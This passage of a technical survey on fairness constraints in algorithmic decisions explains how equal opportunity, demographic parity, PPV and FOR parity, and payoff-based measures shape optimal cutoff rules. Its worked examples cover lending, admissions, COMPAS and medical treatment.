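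The simplest way to express such a preference is a bonus. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines the value of admitting an applicant as their chance of graduating, plus a constant if they belong to an underrepresented group. Colleges in this model differ in the size of the bonus but rank applicants within each group the same way. Suppose places are limited and there is no fairness constraint. If a policy cannot be improved for one of these colleges without becoming worse for another, it must set a cutoff for each group.

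Under equal opportunity, a bonus for admitting students from one group can change the cutoffs for both. The two-group example can represent college admissions, where p is a student's chance of graduating, a place costs c = 0.5, and each student admitted from group 2 brings a bonus b. Admitting a student from group 2 is then worth p + b − c, as if the place cost only c − b. With b = 0.1, group cutoffs are still optimal, but they fall from 0.596 and 0.402 to 0.542 and 0.359, and the common true positive rate (TPR) rises from 64.4% to 70.7%.

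Now let b = 0.6. The bonus exceeds the cost of a place, so the college gains from admitting anyone in group 2, even a student certain to drop out. Without the equal opportunity constraint, it would admit all of group 2 and everyone in group 1 with p of at least 0.5, which gives TPRs of 100% and 75% respectively. To equalize the TPRs with the least loss of utility, it admits everyone in group 1 with p of at least 0.286 and refuses everyone in group 2 with p *above* 0.824, which makes both TPRs 91.8%.

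The college turns away the most promising members of the group it wants to favour because they contribute most to a TPR it has to lower. This requires refusing 3% of group 2. If it refused the least promising applicants instead, it would have to turn away 32% to reach the same TPR and would forgo the bonus on each. *Fairness vs Performance* connects such upper-bound rules with measuring fairness by how decisions affect the people concerned. Here, the decision maker's preference is enough to produce an upper-bound rule under the ordinary definition of equal opportunity.

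As with β, cutoffs that approve from the top remain optimal as long as admitting one more person who would fail lowers the college's utility. This also covers a college for which diversity has diminishing returns, if b is the value of one more student from the group given the current mix. The bonus b may be large when the class has few such students, then drop below the utility the college gives up to fill a place as their number grows.

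Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would rather include concern for equity in the utility than require equal rates. In *Learning to Be Fair*, they simulate a population with two equally large groups, one of which benefits less on average from rides to court. For each possible division of the rides between the groups, they find the largest achievable number of court appearances. These maximums form a curve, and equal opportunity is one point on it. Equal opportunity here means giving rides to the same share of each group's members who would appear only with a ride, and it is the best point only for someone who puts a particular weight on balance between the groups.

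*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, includes a survey of what weight people would choose. In its simulation, 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents have court dates, and Black residents live further away on average. With $10,000 for rides, the policy that produces the most appearances gets 730 additional people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Raising that share to 50% reduces the number to 710. Of 144 Americans who saw a similar choice, only 19% picked the policy that minimised total incarceration. The most common choice matched the make-up of the population, and on average respondents gave 55% of rides to Black residents.

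The survey is small and hypothetical, but it suggests that many people would accept some loss of efficiency for a different distribution. The answers varied too widely to show which utility a decision maker should adopt. Whoever writes down an explicit utility also chooses its weights, whereas a regulator can use the outcomes to check whether TPRs are equal without knowing what the decision maker values.

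Computing the best rule is usually feasible even when it is not a simple cutoff. *Learning to Be Fair* adds up individual payoffs and subtracts a penalty proportional to the absolute difference between spending on each group and average spending. The resulting problem is a linear program, which ordinary software solves in a second or two for 1,000 types of people, ten groups and five possible actions. Equal opportunity would add one linear equation for each pair of groups compared. A squared penalty makes the problem harder. For arbitrary utilities, finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The proof uses a utility that is positive only if numbers attached to the selected people add up to zero, so it has little bearing on the preferences of real institutions.

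### Which objectives the software accepts

ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for setting group cutoffs, has no setting where a lender can enter its own costs or payoffs. It offers five objectives instead, which amount to the following under equal opportunity.

| Objective | Effect under equal opportunity |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (the default) | Maximises immediate utility with c = 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR | If computed over all applicants together, sets c to the share who would repay |
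| Selection rate | Approves everyone |
| True positive rate | Approves everyone |
| True negative rate (1 − FPR) | Refuses everyone |

The last three are useless here, because approving everyone and refusing everyone both satisfy equal opportunity. Since version 0.13.0, the user can also allow a small gap between the groups' TPRs, though not under equalized odds. MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, a tool for the MATLAB programming language, likewise maximises accuracy within limits on unfairness.

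Choosing the wrong objective can reduce utility more than the fairness constraint does. If the lender with c = 0.3 uses the software's default cutoffs, which are for c = 0.5, it keeps 85.9% of its unconstrained utility. With the right cutoffs it would keep 98.4%. Someone who compared the lender's profits before and after could easily blame equal opportunity for the whole loss, when nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the wrong objective.

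The lender can work around the limitation by changing the sample it gives the ThresholdOptimizer. For payoffs of 7 and −3, it trains its model as usual and then supplies past cases in which every repayer appears seven times and every defaulter three times. Accuracy on this sample weights the two kinds of mistake correctly, and the copies leave each group's TPR unchanged. The lender also has to set the software not to retrain the model, because retraining on the copies would distort the scores.

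## Does the solution carry over to other fairness constraints?

A regulator could require groups to have equal rates of something other than true positives (TPR). Suppose the lender still maximises immediate utility, E[D(Y − c)], and knows p. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates (FPRs), the best rule still approves everyone above a cutoff for their group. Under equal positive predictive values (PPVs) or equal false omission rates (FORs), the best rule can instead approve everyone *below* a cutoff. If both the PPV and the FOR must match, one cutoff per group is usually not enough.

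### Demographic parity and equal FPRs

Theorem 3.2 of Corbett-Davies and colleagues covers both of these constraints. It holds for demographic parity because, whatever share of a group the lender approves, it does best to approve the members with the highest p.

The Lagrange multiplier that gave the cutoffs for equal opportunity works here too. It adds to or subtracts from the value of each approval, p − c, according to how much the approval moves the rate that has to match. Every approval raises the approval rate by the same amount, but it raises the FPR in proportion to 1 − p. The best cutoffs therefore satisfy

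Demographic parity: w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ = c,

Equal FPRs: n₁/(1 − t₁) + n₂/(1 − t₂) = (n₁ + n₂)/(1 − c),

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of all applicants, and n₁ and n₂ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would default. Under demographic parity, c is the ordinary average of the cutoffs, weighted by group size. Under equal FPRs, 1 − c is the harmonic mean of 1 − t₁ and 1 − t₂, weighted by the number of defaulters.

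In the two-group example with c = 0.5, the cutoffs under equal false positive rates are 0.570 and 0.430. The lender keeps 96.9% of its unconstrained utility, compared with 91.0% under demographic parity.

### Equal PPV can favour the least promising applicants

Equal PPV means that the same share of borrowers repay in every group. To find the best rule under this constraint, Baumann and colleagues first fix a target PPV, v, and find the best rule for each group at that target. They then choose the v that gives the highest total utility.

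If the lender approves n people whose average p is v, it expects to gain n(v − c), whoever those people are. As long as v is above c, it should therefore approve as many people as it can while keeping the average at v. Theorem 3 gives the rule that does this:

- If v is above the group's base rate (the share of the group who would repay), approve everyone at or above a cutoff.
- If v is below the group's base rate, approve everyone at or below a cutoff.

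The second case follows from how low the average p can be when n members of a group are approved. The average is lowest when they are the n people with the lowest p. This minimum rises with n until everyone is approved, when it equals the base rate. The largest n that still allows an average of v is therefore the one at which the n people with the lowest p average exactly v.

For example, suppose ten applicants have p = 0.1, ten have p = 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. The base rate is 50%, and the target PPV is 40%. The lender can approve the 70 applicants with p of at most 0.7, who average 0.4. Any 71 applicants would average more than that. With c = 0.3, the lender expects to gain 7 units from the 70 applicants it approves, but it refuses the best 20, from whom it would expect to gain 11.

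Equal PPV differs from equal opportunity in how the multiplier changes the value of an approval. Under both constraints, the adjusted value plotted against p is a straight line. Under equal PPV, approving someone with p = v leaves the group's PPV unchanged, so the value at that point is v − c whatever the multiplier is. Changing the multiplier only tilts the line around that point, and a large enough multiplier makes it slope downwards, so that only people with a low p are worth approving. Under equal opportunity, the fixed point is at p = 0, where an approval is worth −c. Since the line starts below zero, it can become positive only by rising, so the people worth approving are always those with the highest p.

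The upper-bound rule requires v to lie between c and the group's base rate. It can therefore be optimal only in a group with a base rate above c, where the lender would make money even if it approved everyone. Baumann and colleagues show such a case in a simulation with c = 0.3 and base rates of 39% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. With a single cutoff of 0.3, the PPVs are 51% in group 0 and 63% in group 1. The table gives the best rules under equal PPV for two population mixes.

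| | Groups of equal size | Group 1 a tenth the size of group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 0 | p of at least 0.44 | p of at least 0.37 |
| Approved in group 1 | p of at least 0.08 | p of at most 0.84 |
| Common PPV | 60% | 56% |

When group 0 is much larger, raising its PPV to 60% means refusing too many profitable customers. The lender earns more by accepting a PPV of 56%, which is below group 1's base rate, and refusing group 1's best applicants to lower that group's PPV to match. Under the simulated distribution, the refused applicants make up about 12% of group 1, and about 90% of them would repay.

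Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone it approves has a higher p than everyone it refuses. Ordinary cutoffs always pass this test, and an upper-bound rule fails it as badly as possible. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a decision maker who maximises accuracy. It gives a condition under which ordinary group cutoffs are optimal. It also shows that, without this condition, they may not be optimal when the minority group is more qualified than the majority.

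Equal FOR reverses the roles of approval and refusal. Refusing someone saves the lender c − p on average, so at a given FOR below c the lender wants to refuse as many people as possible. If the target FOR is above a group's base rate, the best rule refuses everyone at or above a cutoff and approves the rest. This can happen only in a group with a base rate below c.

### Equal PPV can widen the gap in TPRs

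In the two-group example with c = 0.5, neither base rate is above c, so ordinary cutoffs are optimal under equal PPV. They are also optimal there under equal FOR.

| Held equal | Cutoffs, groups 1 and 2 | TPRs | PPVs | Share of unconstrained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500, 0.500 | 75.0%, 50.0% | 75.0%, 66.7% | 100% |
| TPR (equal opportunity) | 0.596, 0.402 | 64.4%, 64.4% | 79.8%, 60.2% | 94.0% |
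| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 0.618, 0.382 | 61.8%, 67.4% | 80.9%, 58.8% | 91.0% |
| FPR | 0.570, 0.430 | 67.5%, 60.4% | 78.5%, 62.0% | 96.9% |
| PPV | 0.447, 0.585 | 80.0%, 37.3% | 72.3%, 72.3% | 97.2% |
| FOR | 0.464, 0.527 | 78.4%, 45.9% | 73.2%, 68.5% | 99.4% |

Requiring equal PPVs moves the cutoffs in the opposite direction from equal opportunity. At a common cutoff, approved applicants in group 2 tend to be closer to the cutoff than those in group 1, so a smaller share of them repay. To equalise the PPVs, the lender raises the cutoff for group 2 and lowers it for group 1. The approval rate in group 2 falls from 25.0% to 17.2%, and the gap between the TPRs grows from 25 percentage points to about 43.

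This costs the lender less than equal opportunity does, but it harms applicants in group 2 who would repay, even if a regulator chose equal PPV to help them. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also warns that constraints meant to improve fairness can leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

The same pattern appears in real data. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on Broward County records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS. Here Y = 1 means that the defendant reoffends and D = 1 means detention, so a lower cutoff is harsher. The base rates are 40% for Caucasian defendants and 49% for everyone else. The table gives the best cutoffs for three ways of weighing the two kinds of mistake, with the Caucasian cutoff first.

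| Payoffs for mistakes (each correct decision is worth 1) | No constraint | Equal PPV | Equal FOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each kind | 0.50 for everyone | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| −10 for detaining someone who would not reoffend, −1 for the other | 0.85 for everyone | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| −10 for releasing someone who would reoffend, −1 for the other | 0.15 for everyone | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

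In five of the six constrained cases, the non-Caucasian group faces the harsher cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the court detains almost all of that group's members. If the group were much smaller, the best rule under equal PPV would release its riskiest defendants.

These results also bear on the dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica criticised the tool because its error rates differed by race. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that PPV and FOR are the appropriate measures and that COMPAS satisfies parity in both. But whether a model satisfies PPV parity depends on the cutoff. In the model trained by Baumann and colleagues, the PPV is 92% in both groups at a cutoff of 0.85, but at a cutoff of 0.15 it is 42% in one group and 50% in the other.

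### Equal PPV and equal FOR together

Sufficiency requires both the PPV and the FOR to match. In each group,

base rate = approval rate × PPV + (1 − approval rate) × FOR.

A common PPV and FOR therefore determine how many people the lender must approve in each group. A cutoff that approves the right number will usually produce the right PPV in only one group. In the other, the PPV will be too high, and the lender will have to select less accurately to lower it.

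Theorem 4 of Baumann and colleagues states that the best rule under sufficiency is unfair within every group except one. Their proof excludes the special case in which cutoffs happen to give every group the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR).

In the two-group example with c = 0.5, the best common PPV is 74.0% and the best common FOR is 26.0%. Group 2 gets a cutoff of 0.61, which approves 15.2% of its members. In group 1, the lender has to approve half of the applicants, with an average p of 0.74. A cutoff of 0.5 would approve half of them, but with an average of 0.75. The lender can lower the average by tossing a coin for 4.1% of group 1 instead of using their scores. Alternatively, it can approve everyone with p between 0.49 and 0.99, which turns away the most reliable 1%. Both rules give the lender the same utility, 93.8% of the unconstrained level. The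 TPRs are 73.9% in group 1 and 33.8% in group 2.

The special case also arises in this example, where cutoffs of 5/9 in group 1 and 2/3 in group 2 give both groups a PPV of 7/9 and an FOR of 5/18. The lender then needs no lottery and never rejects an applicant in favour of a less promising one from the same group. It keeps 92.6% of its utility, so avoiding within-group unfairness lowers its utility by only another 1.2 percentage points. Both TPRs also fall, to 69.1% and 25.9%.

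Baumann and colleagues assume in their proofs that p has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, but real scores often take only a few values. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact solution for such scores if they are calibrated within groups.

They draw each group's achievable combinations of PPV and FOR as a region on a plane, much as Hardt and colleagues did with the FPR and the TPR. For a given approval rate, approving people from the top score downwards, with a lottery at the last score if necessary, gives both the highest PPV and the lowest FOR. Ignoring the score for some people moves the resulting point in a straight line towards the place where PPV and FOR both equal the base rate. The region therefore consists of line segments that fan out from that place to a curved outer boundary.

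A rule satisfies sufficiency if the same point lies in every group's region. The best such point is on the boundary of the area that the regions share, and the algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible PPVs at the values that correspond to fixed cutoffs in either group. Between these values, a single formula describes each group's boundary.
2. In each interval, find where the two boundaries cross, which requires solving a quadratic equation. At every PPV, the group with the higher minimum FOR sets the limit.
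3. Find the point with the lowest loss on each piece of the shared boundary, which requires another quadratic equation.
4. Choose the best of these points and convert it into a rule for each group.

The algorithm needs only the scores, their frequency in each group, and the group sizes. Benger and Ligett applied it to three datasets, with accuracy as the objective.

| | FICO credit scores | COMPAS | Income above $50,000, California |
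|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | White, black | White, black | Men, women |
| PPVs without constraint | 91%, 79% | 66%, 68% | 80%, 76% |
| FORs without constraint | 20%, 13% | 33%, 36% | 17%, 14% |
| PPV and FOR with constraint | 91%, 23% | 64%, 33% | 78%, 15% |
| Accuracy without constraint | 88.2% | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy with constraint | 86.8% | 65.6% | 81.7% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but some people get a less reliable decision. With the credit scores, the rule uses a cutoff for black applicants, but no cutoff produces the required rates for white applicants. With COMPAS, the rule selects every black defendant with a score of at least 5, and again no cutoff produces the required rates for white defendants.

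The income data provide the most realistic test, because Benger and Ligett had to train a model, calibrate it and apply the rule to new people. In the COMPAS test, they assumed the scores were calibrated, giving each score the reoffending rate of both groups combined. On the income data, the gap between the groups averaged 0.5 percentage points in PPV and 0.4 points in FOR over 100 repetitions. They also prove that if no score is off by more than ε, neither gap can exceed 2ε.

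With more groups, the shared area shrinks and may disappear. A lender could still formally satisfy sufficiency through a loophole, by approving everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other. There would then be no second group of borrowers, or of refused applicants, to compare with the first.

### Why the criteria conflict

Sufficiency left a large difference between the TPRs in the two-group example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows with one equation why such differences arise. If b is a group's base rate, then

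FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same TPR and the same FPR, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. Two-year reoffending rates in the COMPAS data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPVs, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfies PPV parity if courts treat scores above 4, or above any higher cutoff, as high risk. ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers could therefore both be right.

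The equation allows equal PPV together with equal opportunity, because the FPRs can differ. In the two-group example, the best rule that satisfies both has a TPR of 50% and a PPV of 66.7% in each group. Group 2 keeps its unconstrained cutoff of 0.5. In group 1 the lender has to discard so much information that it keeps only 62.5% of its total utility, far less than under either constraint alone.

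Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores instead of decisions. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with Y = 1 have the same average score in every group.
- People with Y = 0 have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. To see why, let x be the average score of people with Y = 1, and y the average score of people with Y = 0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so b = bx + (1 − b)y, or

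b(1 − x) = (1 − b)y.

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, both equations can hold only if prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

The problem can remain in practice even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. Under a single cutoff, that group has a higher detention rate and a higher FPR. When base rates are equal, a score that gave everyone the base rate would satisfy all three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, but it would be useless for choosing among people.

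Group cutoffs for equal opportunity avoid this conflict because they change the decisions, not the score, so the score can stay calibrated while the true positive rates match. The conflict arises if the score itself has to treat the groups equally, for example because a judge sees it and makes the decision.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that in that case a calibrated score can satisfy only one error constraint, such as an equal average score among people with Y = 1. To satisfy even that one, the lender withholds information by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of one group with that group's base rate.

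In the two-group example, people who would repay have an average score of 2/3 in group 1 and 1/2 in group 2. Group 1's base rate is also 1/2. To lower the average score of group 1's repayers to 1/2 by this method, the lender would have to give everyone in group 1 a score of 1/2, and could no longer tell its members apart.

### Leaving some decisions open

The impossibility results assume that the algorithm decides every case. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) instead lets the algorithm pass some cases to another process, such as a human reviewer. Among the cases the algorithm decides, the true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate can then all match across groups.

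The lender in the earlier example had 100 applicants in each group and a PPV of 80% in both. Its FORs were 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, and its TPRs were 75% and 50%. Suppose it keeps all its decisions in the first group and all 20 approvals in the second. It keeps only about 13 of the second group's 80 refusals, chosen so that their p averages 0.4, and passes the other 67 people to a loan officer. Among the applicants it decides on, both groups now have a TPR of 75%, an FPR of 33%, a PPV of 80% and an FOR of 40%.

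The method works by making the base rates equal among the people the algorithm decides on. In this example, two-thirds of the second group must therefore wait for a decision, while nobody in the first group does. Whether the whole procedure is fair depends on how the loan officer treats the people who wait.

### Changing what a decision is worth

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, try to equalise the base rates themselves. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes, and Y = 1 means that they do. Complying has a personal cost, which varies from person to person. It also raises the chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR. If the favourable decision is worth r to someone, that person complies when the cost is at most

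r × (TPR − FPR).

Penn and Patty call r the stakes, which an institution can change by adjusting the size of a fine or a benefit. In their solution, the institution first uses lotteries to give both groups the same TPR and FPR, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues. It then sets each group's stakes so that the same share of each group complies. This makes the base rates equal as well as the error rates, so the PPVs are equal too.

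In one example, personal costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. Suppose the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 25% in both groups. If the stakes are 0 in the first group and 2 in the second, half of each group complies. The stakes in the first group need not be 0, but equal compliance always requires the stakes in the second to be 2 higher.

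Theorem 1 proves that suitable stakes that don't discourage compliance in either group always exist in this model. But the same decision then has different consequences for different groups. For example, a lender might have to offer one group larger or cheaper loans. If one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as in this example, the same stakes can't work for both groups.

Common stakes can equalise compliance between the groups if their cost distributions cross. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, strong incentives raise compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, the distributions cross at a negative cost, where people would rather comply than not. Common stakes then equalise compliance only by penalising it, and it falls to 16% in both groups.

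The approach works only if people can still change the relevant behaviour after they learn how the institution will judge them, so it cannot equalise base rates that depend on past convictions or a medical condition. Penn and Patty present their mechanism as a proof that the criteria can be reconciled, not as an optimal policy, and they do not calculate how much utility the decision maker would lose by using it.

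## What if fairness is measured by what people gain or lose?

Equal opportunity counts a positive decision as one unit of benefit for everyone who would succeed and leaves out its effect on everyone else. But a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower in debt and with a lower credit score, so a lender can equalize the TPRs and still make a group worse off. When the lender with only yes-or-no decisions raises the second group's TPR to 75%, that group ends up with 24 repaid loans and 36 defaults instead of 16 and 4. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan benefits one, the group's average member goes from gaining 0.12 units to losing 0.12.

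### A payoff table for applicants

The alternative is to assign a payoff to the person being decided about for each combination of decision and outcome, as for the lender. Fairness then depends on how much the average payoff differs between groups. Baumann compares averages rather than totals because group sizes can vary a lot. The familiar rates are special cases of this average, and differ only in which payoffs they use and which people they include.

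| Rate | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay | Approved, would default | Approved, would repay | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Everyone |
| TPR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | People with Y = 1 |
| FPR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | People with Y = 0 |
| PPV | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | People with D = 1 |
| FOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | People with D = 0 |

The first three rates treat approval as equally good for people who repay and people who default. The last two are harder to interpret as benefits, because the payoff depends only on whether the person would repay, not on the decision.

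If the payoff table can be chosen freely, a default can count as a loss, and payoffs can differ between groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) points out that the same decision may do less harm to people with more resources or a stronger support network. It then adds a social planner who oversees both sides and judges a decision rule by how unequal the groups' average payoffs are.

Equality is only one way to compare the averages. Someone who follows the philosopher John Rawls would try to raise the lowest group average. A prioritarian gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off group, and a sufficientarian asks whether every group reaches some minimum.

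### Thresholds still win, but sometimes upside down

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz ask which decision rules give the best trade-offs between the decision maker's utility and a fairness score. These rules are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The fairness score can be any single number calculated from the groups' average payoffs, such as the gap between two groups' averages or the lower average.

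Their Theorem 3.1 concerns one group. Among all rules that give the group a given average payoff, the best for the decision maker is a threshold on p, approving either everyone at or above a cutoff or everyone below one. Theorem 3.3 extends this to several groups. If a rule did not use a threshold in some group, the decision maker could replace it there with a threshold that leaves the group's average payoff unchanged. The fairness score would stay the same and the decision maker's utility would rise, so the original rule was not a best trade-off. Many pairs of thresholds are still poor trade-offs, so Wilms and Heitz try every pair on a fine grid, in both directions, and discard those that another pair beats.

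They prove Theorem 3.1 with an exchange argument, but the Lagrange multiplier from the earlier sections gives a shorter route. Let g₁ be what a person who would repay gains from being approved instead of refused, and g₀ the same for a person who would default. Someone with success probability p then expects to gain

h(p) = g₁p + g₀(1 − p),

and an approval is worth p − c + λh(p) to the lender once the multiplier λ accounts for the group's average payoff. This is a straight line in p, so it is positive on only one side of some cutoff. The line can slope downwards, in which case the lender approves people below the cutoff.

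To see when that can happen, let s be the value of p at which h(p) = 0. An applicant with p = s neither gains nor loses, so an approval is worth s − c for any λ. Changing λ only tilts the line around that point.

- If s is at or below 0, the line is already negative there. Sloping downwards, it would be negative for everyone, and the lender would approve nobody.
- If s is at or above 1, the line is positive there. Sloping downwards, it would be positive for everyone, and the lender would approve the whole group.
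- If g₁ = g₀, as for the approval rate, λ moves the line up or down and never changes its slope.

An upper-bound threshold is therefore possible only if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, which means that approval is good for people with one outcome and bad for people with the other. Equal opportunity and equal PPV fit the same pattern, with fixed points at p = 0 and at the target PPV, respectively.

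The proof leaves out one case, where applicants break even at the same p as the lender (s = c). The lender's utility from the group is then a fixed multiple of the group's average payoff, so every rule with the same average payoff is equally good for the lender, whether or not it uses a threshold.

### An example with a harmful treatment

Wilms and Heitz illustrate the theorem with two simulated groups of equal size, in which p averages 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The decision maker gains 1 from a correct positive decision and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, so c is 1/3. The person gains 1 from a positive decision if Y = 1 and loses 1 if Y = 0, so s is 0.5. Their example is a treatment that can save the lives of people who have a disease but has severe side effects for people who do not.

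For these two distributions, the best trade-offs use ordinary cutoffs in both groups as long as the gap between the average payoffs is more than about 0.18. To shrink the gap further, the decision maker has to switch to an upper-bound threshold in group 1. The table shows that switch, the rules that close the gap completely, and the rule that helps the worse-off group most.

| Rule | Treated in group 0 | Treated in group 1 | Average payoff, groups 0 and 1 | Share of unconstrained utility |
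|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | p of at least 0.33 | p of at least 0.33 | 0.01, 0.27 | 100% |
| Gap of 0.18 | p of at least 0.42 | Everyone | 0.07, 0.25 | 97% |
| No gap, ordinary cutoffs only | p of at least 0.43 | p of at least 0.84 | 0.07, 0.07 | 40% |
| No gap, best rule | p of at least 0.44 | p below 0.73 | 0.07, 0.07 | 64% |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off group | p of at least 0.50 | p of at least 0.33 | 0.08, 0.27 | 92% |

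The decision maker starts by raising the cutoff in group 0, which spares people whom the treatment would probably harm. In group 1 it lowers the cutoff and treats people with a low p, because the harm to them lowers the group's average. Once it treats everyone in group 1, it can lower the average further only by withholding treatment from people who would benefit. Refusing someone with p = 1 takes away a benefit of 1 and lowers the decision maker's utility by 1. Refusing someone with p = 0.6 takes away an expected benefit of 0.2 and lowers its utility by 0.4, which is twice as much per unit of benefit. The decision maker therefore loses the least utility per unit by refusing the people who would benefit most.

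When no gap between the groups is allowed, the best rule refuses 29% of group 1, and about 81% of the people it refuses have the disease. Group 0 gains little from this. A decision maker who tried to help the worse-off group instead would raise that group's average slightly more, keep far more utility and use ordinary cutoffs in both groups. The perverse result comes from combining payoffs that can be negative with a demand for equality, and in this example the demand for equality is the part to give up.

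The theorems have two main limits. First, they cover a single fairness score, so they do not apply to equalized odds or sufficiency, each of which sets two conditions. The result itself can fail under two conditions, since the best rule under equalized odds in the two-group example needed a lottery in group 1. Second, the payoffs may differ between groups but not between members of the same group. If a loan matters more to some applicants than to others with the same p, the lender's best rule may have to take that into account, as it did when loans differed in size.

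### Who counts as qualified?

A payoff table replaces "receives a positive decision" with "gains from the decision". Equal opportunity also restricts the comparison to people with Y = 1, which becomes a problem if the decision itself can change Y. *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2023) generalises both the positive-decision criterion and this restriction.

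Let W be the person's benefit from a decision rule, and call the result good for the person if W is at least τ. Likewise, the result is good for the decision maker if its cost is at most ρ. A person is qualified, written Γ = 1, if *some* available decision rule would produce a result that is good for both. Utility-based equal opportunity requires that

Pr(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = 0) = Pr(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = 1).

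Without the condition Γ = 1, the equation gives a utility-based version of demographic parity. Blandin and Kash also define versions that compare average benefits, but they prefer the cutoff τ because a few extreme values can dominate an average. If the benefit is D itself, the cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, τ = 1, and ρ = 0, then the qualified people are exactly those with Y = 1. The equation then becomes the original definition of equal opportunity.

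The difference matters when a court decides whether to release someone (D = 1) and Y = 1 means the person does not reoffend. Four types of people are possible.

| Type | If released | If detained | Y = 1 | Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not reoffend | Does not reoffend | Always | Yes |
| Backlash | Does not reoffend | Reoffends | Only if released | Yes |
| Preventable | Reoffends | Does not reoffend | Only if detained | No |
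| Dangerous | Reoffends | Reoffends | Never | No |

Suppose each of two groups has 100 safe and 100 preventable people. In the first group, the court releases 80 safe people and nobody else. All 200 people have Y = 1, so the TPR is 80/200 = 40%. In the second group, the court releases 60 safe people and 50 preventable ones, who go on to reoffend. Now 150 people have Y = 1, so the TPR is 60/150, again 40%. The court has satisfied equal opportunity because its decisions changed who counts as qualified. Under Blandin and Kash's definition, the rate is 80% for the first group and 60% for the second.

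Nobody can check this criterion from a table of decisions and outcomes, because the court sees what a person did after release or after detention, never both. So it has to estimate how many people of each type there are.

Blandin and Kash also compare six classifiers on 1,000 German loan records, where approving a bad risk costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. When fairness between men and women was measured by approval rates or TPRs, it seemed to trade off against cost, but under utility-based demographic parity the lower-cost classifiers were also fairer. This finding depends largely on the choice of τ. Blandin and Kash count any outcome except a default as good for the applicant, including the refusal of someone who would have repaid. The measure therefore compares only how often men and women receive loans they cannot repay, and approving those loans is also the lender's most expensive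 mistake.

### The outcome curve

So far the payoffs have been numbers that somebody chose. Liu and colleagues use a quantity that people can observe, the change in a borrower's credit score after the loan. In their model the score rises if the borrower repays, falls after a default, and stays the same if the lender refuses the loan. In their simulation a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. A borrower's expected change is then

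75p − 150(1 − p) = 225(p − 2/3),

so a loan is expected to help people with p above 2/3 and to harm everyone else.

The outcome curve shows a group's average change in score as the lender approves a larger share of the group from the top down. In group 2 of the two-group example, the average change when the lender approves a share β is

75β(1 − 2√β) points.

The curve rises until the lender approves 11.1% of the group, which is everyone with p above 2/3. It then falls, because further loans go to people who will probably lose points, and reaches zero at 25%. Approving more than 25% lowers the group's average score, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. They call it relative harm when the group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximises profit.

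They assume that the lender is more cautious than the borrowers should be, since it loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest otherwise. Here that means c is above 2/3. A lender that maximises profit then stays on the part of the curve where the group gains, so it never causes active harm.

### When equal opportunity helps, stalls or harms

Fairness constraints usually raise the approval rate in the disadvantaged group. If the lender was approving fewer people than would be best for the group, this moves the group up the outcome curve, but raising the rate past the curve's peak lowers the group's average outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and demographic parity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In the two-group example, all three can occur under equal opportunity. The table shows the average change in group 2's score, in points.

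| c | Group 2's share of applicants | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | +1.8 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| 0.7 | 50% | +2.7 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
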